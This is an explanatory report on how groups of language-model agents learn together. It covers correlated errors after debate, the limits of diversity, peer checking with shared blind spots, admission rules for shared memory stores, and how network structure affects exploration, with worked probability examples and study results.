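Some of the correlation comes from questions that are easy or hard for every copy, whether or not the copies exchange answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna removed this part by using first-round answers on MMLU-Hard to estimate difficulty. The remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 in the placebo version. This is the clearest evidence in the study that reading each other's answers made the agents err together.

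They also derived how quickly a team converges. If each agent reads k colleagues per round for t rounds, and reading one colleague who holds the most common answer gives an agent in the minority a probability q of adopting it, the correlation becomes approximately

ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − q)^(kt)

where ρ₀ is the correlation before the conversation. Suppose that ρ₀ is 0.5 and q is 0.05. Reading nine colleagues in each of two rounds then raises the correlation to 0.80, and so does reading two colleagues in each of nine rounds. The experiments roughly confirmed that only the product kt matters, except when all the reading took place in a single round. Smaller discussion groups therefore delay agreement, but more rounds bring it back.

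Debate leads to a ceiling because the formula doesn't include the size of the team. If ρ₀ and q stay the same as agents join, the correlation ρ does too, and N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ. Removing the ceiling would require both ρ₀ and q to shrink towards zero as the team grows.

The experiment is a narrow test of collective learning. Most of its models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the agents had no tools, no separate roles and no memory from one question to the next. They all started with the same information, so they could combine their judgments but had no different experience to share. But stronger models were no more independent. In debates on arithmetic, c was 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.77 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 0.95 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Greater accuracy accounts for part of this rise, because agents that are right more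 often also agree on the correct answer more often.

The fits couldn't have shown super-linear growth either. Bertalanič and Fortuna restricted b to values between 0 and 1, but allowing higher values would have made no difference, because their formula keeps N_eff below N for every b as long as c is positive. Thirty agents also can't give more than thirty different answers.

### Can diversity be engineered?

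Designers can mix models, prompts, tools and data so that the agents make different errors, instead of building a team from identical copies. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues for this with a theory and an experiment.

The theory begins with an upper bound. Let X be a question, Y its correct answer and Z everything that the agents write. The information that the agents' text provides about the answer can't exceed the initial uncertainty:

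I(Z; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X)

If a question has four equally likely answers, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits, so a team of any size can supply at most 2 bits of information about the answer. This limit applies to any source of information, but only for a fixed question. Agents that bring new questions add uncertainty, so the limit doesn't cap how much a growing group can learn in total.

How fast a team approaches the bound depends on what Yang and colleagues call effective channels, the independent lines of evidence in its output. If each channel has a probability α of supplying any given piece of missing evidence, K channels recover on average a share of at least

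1 − (1 − α)^K

With α = 0.3, one channel recovers 30% of the information, two recover 51% and ten recover 97%. The returns diminish as they do with overlapping discoveries. Identical agents do worse because adding them hardly increases K.

In the experiment, teams of 2 to 16 agents took seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The agents ran on three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some teams used one model, and others mixed them. Agents either had the same prompt or played different characters, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The table shows the results for teams that voted. Teams that debated had similar scores.

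| Team | Best average accuracy at any size | Smallest team that matched 16 identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 65.5% | 16 |
| Same model, different characters | 66.0% | 8 |
| Different models, same prompt | 71.5% | 4 |
| Different models and characters | 76.9% | 2 |

The study's most striking result is that two diverse agents scored 67.7%, compared with 65.3% for sixteen identical ones. This is weak evidence that diverse agents correct one another. When two agents vote for different answers, neither answer has a majority. If chance breaks the tie, the pair's accuracy is exactly the average of its members' accuracies, so any advantage must come from better members. The baseline averages over all three models, but a pair includes at most two, so leaving out the weakest would raise the pair's score without any cooperation.

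The results for larger teams are more persuasive, since a vote among four or more agents can correct individual errors. The fair comparison would still be with the best of the three models, because a mixture can beat their average just by including a strong one. Teams of identical agents also stopped improving at about four agents, and diverse teams at about eight.

Different characters on their own raised the best score by only half a percentage point, while different models raised it by 6 points. Yet characters make agents sound more varied. Yang and colleagues estimated the number of effective channels from how much the agents' texts differed in meaning, as judged by another neural network. On a set of school science questions, different characters raised this estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 points. Different models raised the estimate only to 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points.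 A new prompt seems to change how an agent expresses itself more than what it knows. Characters helped more when combined with different models, adding about 5 points to the best score of the mixed teams.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested mixed teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. On MMLU-Hard, c fell from 0.85 for Qwen alone to 0.54 for the mixture. This raises the predicted ceiling from 1.2 effective agents to 1.9, but the teams themselves improved much less.

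| Test | c, Qwen only | c, mixed | N_eff of 30, Qwen only | N_eff of 30, mixed | N_eff of 30, Ministral only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.57 | 0.35 | 1.79 | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| GPQA | 0.81 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.56 |

The last column casts doubt on the improvement, because teams made up entirely of Ministral agents gave more varied answers than the mixed teams on all three tests. Much of the apparent benefit of mixing may therefore come from having fewer Qwen agents, which agree with each other unusually often. The mixed teams answered fewer questions, so the comparison is rough and we can't tell from the study how much mixing changed accuracy.

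Adding more model families would eventually run into a ceiling as well. In a team with equal numbers from G families, the average correlation in a large team is

ρ = ρ_same/G + ρ_different × (1 − 1/G)

where ρ_same applies to two agents from one family and ρ_different to two agents from different families. After debate in the mixed teams, agreement on this scale averaged 0.82 within a family and 0.76 between families. One family therefore has a ceiling of 1.21 effective agents, three have 1.28, and an unlimited number would have 1.31. These values count agreement on right answers too, so they understate how much independent evidence the agents have. But they show why variety among models helps only as far as the models are really different, and conversation had already brought these agents closer together.

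There is better evidence that agents with different knowledge have more to teach each other. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already practiced the task, using 12 such pairs on 15 language tasks. The teachers were initially 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the students, but the students improved by 7.4 points and overtook them. The students improved most on tasks where they and their teachers had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

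The students also learned some things they probably couldn't have learned alone. The researchers trained a second copy of each student on the correct answers, then looked at new questions that this copy still got wrong but the teacher got right. The students trained by the teacher answered 42% of these correctly. Identical copies with identical experience would have no such questions to learn from, but copies of the same base model might if their experience differed, as when EvolveNet's clients each worked with a different software library. Giving agents different experience may therefore help a group more than giving them different characters to play.

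## When does checking by other agents make shared knowledge more reliable?

Many shared stores rely on peer checking to keep errors out, but agents that make the same mistakes may approve one another's errors. Peer checking works under four conditions. Checkers must be more likely to accept true lessons than false ones. Their errors must differ from the author's and from one another's. They must see the evidence for a lesson as well as its conclusion. Finally, a rejected lesson must stay out of the store or be corrected.

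### What the conditions require

Bayes' rule gives the effect of one check on the odds, meaning the ratio of true lessons to false ones:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of true lessons accepted / share of false lessons accepted)

A checker that accepts 90% of true lessons and 90% of false ones discards a tenth of the lessons without changing the odds that a stored lesson is true. A checker makes the store less reliable if it accepts false lessons more readily than true ones, which can happen when false claims look well supported. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents with a shared store, in scenarios where false claims often came with supporting text. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judged which claims to admit, it admitted 47.3% of the false ones and 43.5% of the true ones.

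A checker that is accurate in general can also miss the mistakes that a particular author makes. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) examines questions on which one changed verdict could decide a panel's vote. An extra answer from the panel's own model was right 65.4% of the time overall but only 44.1% of the time on these questions. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was right about 86% of the time both overall and on these questions. Some of the drop is a selection effect, because a close vote means that the panel's model is unsure, but these are also the questions on which a panel most needs help.

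Without evidence, a checker can only compare a claim with what it already believes. *JuryProbe* (2026) reports on panels of language models that judged factual claims with no reference documents. For one kind of altered claim, the judges agreed in accepting false ones 3 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. For another kind, they did so 18 times as often. These figures include only claims that a stronger model had recognized as false, so the panels didn't fail just because the claims were impossible to judge.

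Checking keeps out fewer false lessons if authors can resubmit after a rejection. If a checker accepts 20% of false lessons and judges each submission independently, an author allowed three attempts has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of getting a false lesson accepted. Rejections are more useful when they explain what is wrong. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), agents wrote skills and revised them after a separate verifier reviewed each draft. Without the verifier, the pass rate on the test tasks fell from 71.1% to 41.1%, although the agents still learned whether each draft passed or failed. The 41.1% comes from a single run, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a pass or fail result alone does little to help an author improve a draft.

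Checks also need to come early enough for agents to fix the errors they find. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 193 runs in which single agents worked on long computer tasks. The third of runs with the most checking passed 74% of the time, compared with 36% for the third with the least. Agents did most of their checking just before they stopped. The audit doesn't prove that checking caused the successes, since an agent that is making no progress may have nothing worth checking.

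### A shared blind spot

Suppose 70% of proposed lessons are true. Each checker accepts 90% of true lessons and 20% of false ones, and a lesson enters the store only if every checker accepts it. Of 1,000 proposals, 700 are true and 300 are false. With one checker, 630 true lessons and 60 false ones enter the store, so 91.3% of the stored lessons are true. With three checkers who err independently, 510 true lessons and about 2 false ones enter, so 99.5% are true.

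Now let one false lesson in ten fool every checker. To keep the average false acceptance at 20%, each checker must accept one in nine of the other false lessons, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Each checker on its own has exactly the same error rates as before, so nobody would discover the blind spot by measuring the checkers' error rates one at a time. With k checkers, the share of the store that is true becomes

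0.7 × 0.9^k / (0.7 × 0.9^k + 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^k))

| Checks | True lessons admitted | False admitted, independent errors | Store true, independent errors | False admitted, shared blind spot | Store true, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 60 | 91.3% | 60 | 91.3% |
| 2 | 567 | 12 | 97.9% | 33 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 510 | 2 | 99.5% | 30 | 94.4% |
| 10 | 244 | 0 | over 99.9% | 30 | 89.1% |
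| 22 | 69 | 0 | over 99.9% | 30 | 69.7% |

After three checks, nearly all the remaining false lessons are the 30 in the blind spot. Each further check discards a tenth of the surviving true lessons and almost no false ones. With 22 checks, the store is slightly less reliable than with none.

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines admission precision as the share of the store that is true, and admission recall as the share of true proposals that are admitted. Even when errors are independent, ten checks achieve near-perfect precision but cut recall to 35%.

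Precision declines only if every checker has a veto and checkers reject true lessons at random. If they all reject the same tenth of the true lessons, 630 remain however many checks there are, and precision levels off at 95.5%. If a majority vote is enough, a large panel admits nearly all 700 true lessons along with the 30 false ones, for a precision of 95.9%. Neither change removes the blind spot. Giving every member a veto is especially unsuitable for large groups, because a hundred checkers that each reject a tenth of true lessons at random would admit only about one true lesson in 38,000.

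Adding a different kind of check helps more than adding similar ones. If each lesson must pass one peer and then an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the peers' errors, 97.9% of the stored lessons are true. Adding more peers with the shared blind spot never reaches that figure under either rule.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the general case, in which each error has its own probability of fooling a checker. The errors that survive the early checks are the ones most likely to fool a checker, so later checks remove a smaller share of them. In one of the paper's examples, half of the candidate answers are right, a checker accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and two checkers' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, compared with 0.44 in the lesson example. After ten checks, 98.2% of accepted answers are right.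 If the checks were independent, 99.9994% would be right, so assuming independence underestimates the failure rate about 3,000-fold.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data and didn't measure how large the correlation is in practice. Two verdicts on each of a set of wrong answers are enough to estimate it, but the errors must be ones the answering agent made itself. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from outside. An agent on the same model with a fresh context may therefore check an answer better than the agent that wrote it, even if the two share other weaknesses.

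### Does agreement show that an answer is true?

Agents can vote on any question, so peer agreement would be convenient if it could replace verification. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can, using five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions on each of three topics (facts, common sense and events after their training), plus 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question 25 times, which gave 125 votes per question across all five. The table compares a single answer with the majority of one model's 25 answers.

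| Model | Facts, one answer | Facts, majority | Expert questions, one answer | Expert questions, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Pooling the models gave no consistent improvement either, and no voting method predicted events better than chance. The researchers also tried weighting votes by the models' stated confidence. Another method, called "surprisingly popular", chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. It can work when a minority knows the truth and knows that most others don't. On the expert questions, its choice was wrong 80% of the time.

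These results show that agreement isn't a reliable sign of truth, but they don't rule out that voting sometimes helps. With 100 questions, each majority score has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, which could easily hide a modest gain. The expert questions are an unusually harsh test because Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that leading models had failed. The models also voted without tools or documents and didn't review one another's reasoning.

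Voting did better in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where one strong model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem and the researchers compared methods for picking the best one. Choosing by agreement with other models beat using a single model as verifier on all seven benchmarks, by 1.3 to 26.7 percentage points. It also beat a vote among the first model's own answers on every benchmark, by 0.5 to 20 points. The researchers attribute the advantage to different models making different errors.

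The type of question probably explains part of the disagreement. Two agents that make unrelated slips in a calculation seldom get the same wrong number, so a match is good evidence that both are right. But on a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match. Wrong answers cluster even in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that on one set of problems, when a model's most frequent answer was wrong, a single mistake accounted for 65–87% of its wrong answers.

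A vote can also waste knowledge that a group already has. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model scored 90.5%, but identifying it requires marking the models' answers against a key, which is a form of outside testing.

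### Tests from outside the group

An outside test checks a claim by a method such as running a program, verifying a formal proof or doing a physical experiment, rather than by relying on an agent's opinion. If all the agents share a misconception, it doesn't affect the result unless it affected how they designed the test.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a lesson is true. Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs someone tried. A proof checker guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement expresses what the author meant. Experiments can also give wrong results. If an experiment confirms 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and 70% of the tested claims are true, then 97.4% of the confirmed claims are true. If only 10% of the tested claims are true, 64% of the confirmed claims are true.

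*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that imperfect tests limit how much a weak model can improve by trying again until an answer passes. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be correct. With the checker from the worked example, if 30% of an author's proposals are true, 65.9% of its accepted lessons will be true, however often it tries. An author whose proposals are true 70% of the time does better than that without a checker.

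Stroebl and colleagues demonstrated the effect on short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to find which programs actually worked. A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong, so several of these models couldn't have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computation was free. This is because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and programs that pass on hard tasks are more likely to be wrong. The models are now old, but the same limit on what repeated attempts can achieve applies to any author and any checker that sometimes accepts errors.

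*DIANOIA* (2026) classifies tasks by the quality of the available test. It treats programming tasks with tests as having complete verification, mathematical word problems as having a weaker substitute, and many open questions as having none. One of its examples of complete verification is MBPP, a set of programming tasks whose tests are complete only in the sense that they determine the benchmark score. In earlier experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, MBPP's original tests let wrong programs through.

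*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tries to make checking by models more reliable. One component proposes specific errors in a solution, and a validator then votes on each proposed error, 16 times in one version. Giving the validator a specific claim to confirm or reject should reduce false alarms, but it can't help with an error that no component proposes.

### Stores with different filters

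*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared three rules for adding to a memory store: keep everything, keep what a language model approves, or keep what matches the known correct result. A fourth version started with the same examples and never added any. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and answered questions about health records, predicted a car's path and identified network attacks.

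| What enters the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matches the correct result | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than adding nothing to the store. Agents tended to copy the stored solution to a similar task, including its errors, and then stored the result. Filtering with a language model always worked better than no filter, but in driving it was still worse than adding nothing. Filtering against the correct result worked best for all three agents. Each store served one agent, so the experiment compares the filters but doesn't measure how the difference between them changes with group size.

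*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) makes a similar comparison for written lessons. On tasks in which agents operate apps through code, lessons raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the model could see the correct answers while writing them, and to 57.2% when it couldn't. The agents had already learned much of what worked by running the code. A task of labeling financial terms provided no such feedback. There, lessons that the model wrote as it worked raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the model could see the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it couldn't. Results on a second financial task were good either way, so a lack of outside feedback isn't always harmful.

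The teams studied by Li and colleagues are closer to collective learning, because several agents wrote to one store and another agent had to answer questions from that store alone. The table shows which claims entered the store when all the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.

| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of cited sources | 67% | 53% |
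| Language-model judge | 47% | 44% |
| Discount sources that look like copies | 25% | 11% |
| Require an authoritative type of source | 12% | 35% |

Only the last rule clearly favored true claims, and it depended on honest labels. When a reworded copy of a false claim was labeled as an official register, the agent reading the store adopted the claim 70% of the time. The rules that discount copies rejected word-for-word copies but let most reworded ones through. Even knowing exactly who had copied whom didn't solve the problem, because two independent sources can both be wrong. When the store contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the agent repeated the claim 97–99% of the time.

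Filters on skill libraries have had smaller effects with strong models. *SKILLSVOTE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) admitted a discovery to its library only if it came from successful work and seemed reusable. On 89 command-line tasks, this library raised the success rates of three OpenAI models by 2.6, 1.1 and 0.9 percentage points. A simpler method that turned finished runs into skills without this filter raised the first model's rate by 2.6 points but lowered the other two by 4.1 and 1.0 points. The systems also differed in other ways, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

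### Why lessons are harder to check than answers

A lesson is meant to apply to future tasks, so it can't be checked against a single question the way an answer can. A task may succeed because the agent used the lesson, or because it ignored the lesson and found its own solution. It may also fail for an unrelated reason, such as a website being down. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each run into smaller pieces of work and try to identify which skill, if any, shaped each piece. A language model makes this judgment, so the judgment also needs checking.

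Many lessons are true only under certain conditions, and a memory can do harm without being false if an agent applies it in the wrong context. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), agents applied remembered preferences to questions in unrelated fields. Leaving out memories with low influence scores, with no other change, reduced such failures from 42.5% to 25.0%. A lesson can also help with some tasks and hurt others. In *SkillGen* (2026), early versions of a skill repaired some failures and caused new ones, so checking only the tasks that had failed before would have missed the new failures.

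Testing whether a skill runs is much easier than testing whether it helps. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes a library that accepts a skill after it has run successfully, handled artificial data and produced stable outputs. These tests catch broken code, but a skill could pass all of them and still be a poor way to do the job.

Stored lessons can go out of date, so checking them once on entry isn't enough. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) gives the example of a user's home city, which may be correct when an agent stores it and wrong a month later. Xiong and colleagues tested continued checking by deleting a stored example if it had come up often enough and the tasks that used it had scored poorly on average. When they measured success against correct results, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model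 judged success, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge's mistakes now affected both which examples entered the store and which stayed there.

Judging lessons by their later effects also takes many trials. Suppose a lesson raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 55%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a test would need about 1,560 tasks with the lesson and as many without it. An agent that completes ten tasks a day would take more than ten months, but a hundred agents would need only about three days. This speedup is linear in the number of agents. If a hundred agents also propose a hundred times as many lessons, each lesson takes as long to test as it did for one agent, unless the group can test several lessons on the same tasks.

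## Can more sharing make a group learn worse?

A group that shares every result at once spreads good solutions quickly, but it may stop looking for better ones. Researchers call the use of known solutions exploitation and the search for new ones exploration. Suppose ten agents are trying to speed up a program, and one soon finds a trick that cuts its running time by 20%. The other nine can adopt the trick within minutes, and some of them may drop work that would have taken longer but cut the running time by 60%.

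### Four researchers and a better treatment

More sharing can make a group learn worse even when everyone reasons correctly. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007), four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact better. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so at first only two of them, C and D, try the new one. Both are unlucky and each get a result that had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

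| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

By Bayes' rule, each bad result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If the researchers share their results, even D's probability falls below one half, and all four switch to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment by working on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. If D had seen only her own result, she would have run another trial of the new treatment.

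There is a 16% chance that both results in the first round are bad. If later trials carry the same weight, a group that shares everything has a 25% chance of having abandoned the better treatment after two rounds, compared with 6% for researchers who keep their results to themselves. But A and B never try the better treatment unless results are shared. Two good shared results in the first round, which have a 36% chance, are enough to persuade them both.

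Zollman simulated larger groups with a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Agents choose between the old method, which works 50% of the time, and the new one, which works 50.1% of the time. They know only that the new method's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every agent tries its preferred method 1,000 times and updates its belief from its own results and those of its contacts. Zollman compared a complete network, where every agent sees everyone's results, with a cycle, where each agent sees only its own and those of two neighbors. Groups in the cycle settled on the better method more often but took longer.

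In a sparse network, an agent's unlucky results reach only a few others. Zollman compared groups of six after disappointing results with the new method. About four times as many agents changed methods in a complete network as in the most reliable sparse one. When only one agent still used the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

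### How often would this matter?

The two methods in these simulations are very hard to tell apart. A batch of 1,000 trials of the better method gives 501 successes on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so nearly half of all batches make it look worse than the old one. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. In groups of ten, the cycle's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. At that success rate, only about 6% of batches are misleading.

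The cycle's advantage in accuracy also shrank as groups grew. With a hundred agents and the original success rates, the complete network settled on the better method in 99.12% of runs and needed 20 rounds on average. The cycle settled on it in every run but needed 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as many.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse networks help only in small groups that collect little data per round and compare nearly equal options. They also point out that sharing less data would be an odd response to having too little of it. They suggest instead letting everyone see all the data but requiring more evidence before anyone drops an option, or having some agents keep testing the less promising one. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents did better in a cycle than in a complete network when they tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time, but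 the complete network was better when they tried it 35% of the time.

The criticism is persuasive for large groups of agents with fast, accurate tests. However, the model assigns each agent a random starting belief, so a large group nearly always includes some agents willing to try the new method. Copies of one language model may all start with the same preference. If they all prefer the old method, none of them tests the new one, and ten thousand agents learn no more about it than one.

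### Searching for the highest hill

Most problems have far more than two possible solutions. Researchers often picture the solutions as points in a landscape, where height represents quality. An agent that accepts only small improvements climbs the nearest hill and stays there, even if another hill is higher.

In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents that copied more successful colleagues. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because slower networks searched more thoroughly.

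An experiment with people gave the opposite result. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts ran 256 web games with groups of 16 people. Players had 15 rounds to search a hidden map for high payoffs, and each saw the choices and payoffs of three others. The researchers used eight networks, with an average path between two players of 2.2 to 3.9 steps. Groups with shorter average paths earned more, even on complex maps.

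Differences in how agents copy can explain both results. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated groups of 100 agents, each of which looked at three contacts. Depending on the version, each agent considered either the solution of its most successful contact or the most common solution among the three. In both versions, the agent adopted that solution only if doing so raised its payoff, and otherwise tried changing one element of its own.

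On complex problems, slow networks did better than fast ones when agents copied their most successful contact, but worse when agents copied the most common solution. Copying the most common solution was the better rule in every network. It spread solutions more slowly, which left agents more time to explore. Mason and Watts's players seem to have followed a similar rule, since they were much more likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts had chosen.

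A shared store that lists its highest-scoring lesson first encourages agents to copy the most successful lesson, and fast networks did worse under that rule. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the same pattern in 16 data-science competitions where people adopted only better solutions. Groups with slower networks consistently found better statistical models.

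The effect also depends on what the group shares. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models agents that can combine their skills as well as copy. Highly connected networks were better when agents mostly collaborated, but networks that spread information slowly were better when they mostly copied. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working independently.

In *Facts and Figuring* (2014), people searched for clues and proposed theories about them. In the most tightly clustered networks, where a player's contacts were also connected to each other, groups found more new clues per search but proposed fewer distinct theories. These groups still had the best collective results. This suggests that groups may benefit from sharing observations immediately and conclusions later, though the experiment didn't test this.

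### Discoveries that need two paths

Keeping lines of work separate can be especially useful when the best discovery combines the results of two of them. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this with a game in which people mixed ingredients to make more powerful ones. As *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* explains, the game had two paths of discovery, and the most powerful ingredient required the final product of both. *Collective minds* describes groups of six people who either worked together throughout or formed three pairs that exchanged members twice. Only the groups split into pairs completed both paths and combined the results.

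This may be because separate pairs are more likely to explore both paths. If each pair chose a path by tossing a coin, the three pairs would cover both paths 75% of the time, while a group of six that always followed its first success would cover only one. The pairs still had to exchange members so that someone would have both products to combine.

Language-model agents show a similar pattern. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024), agents played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to make new ones such as steam. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than fully connected groups.

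Later work suggests that the content of messages matters more than their number. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) used the same game, with 720 elements, and let each agent receive at most 20 memories of past combinations per step. A language model wrote and improved programs that determined which memories to send to which agents. For example, a program could send a failed combination only to agents that had both ingredients and might repeat the mistake.

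In groups of ten, the best programs from five separate searches led to 33% more distinct discoveries, on average, than the best standard scheme. The standard schemes ranged from no sharing to sending each agent as many random memories as it could receive. When the researchers kept the senders, recipients, timing and number of messages the same but chose the memories at random, the advantage disappeared. Most of the agents followed rules that imitate human players, and language-model agents took part only in a test of whether the programs worked in other groups. The method requires a central program with access to what every agent knows.

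The 2026 review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* reports that communities of language models largely follow the human pattern, in which efficient networks favor exploitation and slower ones preserve diversity. It adds that designers can remove many of the messages between agents with little loss.

### When every agent starts in the same place

Separate groups preserve diversity only if they have some to begin with. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, repeated Mason and Watts's game with groups of 16 language-model agents, all using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. With the standard instructions, the agents tended to start at the center of the map, and the network made no significant difference. When the researchers added one sentence telling agents to choose their first point at random, agents in networks with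 shorter paths earned more, as people had in the original experiment.

The sentence raised the average payoff by more than three times the estimated difference across the eight networks. On the hardest maps, only about 5% of points had a payoff of 80 or more. Sixteen agents choosing at random have a 56% chance of finding at least one such point, but if they all choose the same point, the group tries only one.

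He and colleagues tested a single model, so other models may start elsewhere or explore more. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied only whose past actions each agent could see, and it also cautions that its finding is "not a model-invariant law".

Using different models may not add many starting points. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. They found similar repetition on other open-ended requests, within single models and between models from different companies.

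This is a problem for collective learning because a group most needs variety on open-ended questions, such as what to try next. If nine agents in ten start with one of the same two ideas, a hundred agents contribute at most ten other starting points. The test probably overstates the problem for working agents, which also respond to different data, tools and error messages. Krause (2026), in *Collective Intelligence*, explains that extra members improve a group's decisions only if they collect information at least partly independently.

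### How a false lesson gains support

A false lesson in a shared store can be harder to correct than an unlucky trial, because the runs that use it may count as evidence for it. Suppose an agent fails to open a website during a brief outage and writes that the site blocks automated access, so agents should use an archived copy. The next agent reads this, uses the archive, finishes its task and records a success, so the lesson appears to have worked. As in Zollman's example, the group has stopped testing the option that would reveal the mistake.

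Xiong and colleagues saw the same mechanism when each agent had its own store. The agent copied errors, and the copies became examples for later tasks. In a shared store, every member could copy the error and make it seem better supported.

A simple model shows how long such an error can last. A store starts with one true and one false entry on the same question. Each run picks an entry at random, follows it and adds another entry that agrees with it. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The share of false entries eventually settles anywhere between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely, and the first few runs largely determine where. In a variant of the model, an agent that picks a false entry has some chance of noticing the error and writing a true entry instead.

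| Chance of noticing the error | Average false share at 1,000 entries | Average false share at 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 27% | 22% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

A group ten times as large fills the store ten times as fast. But if agents notice only one error in ten, the extra entries reduce the share of false entries by about a fifth. Better detection helps much more than a larger group. Giving more weight to frequently retrieved entries, as *OpenKAGE* does, would make an early error even harder to displace.

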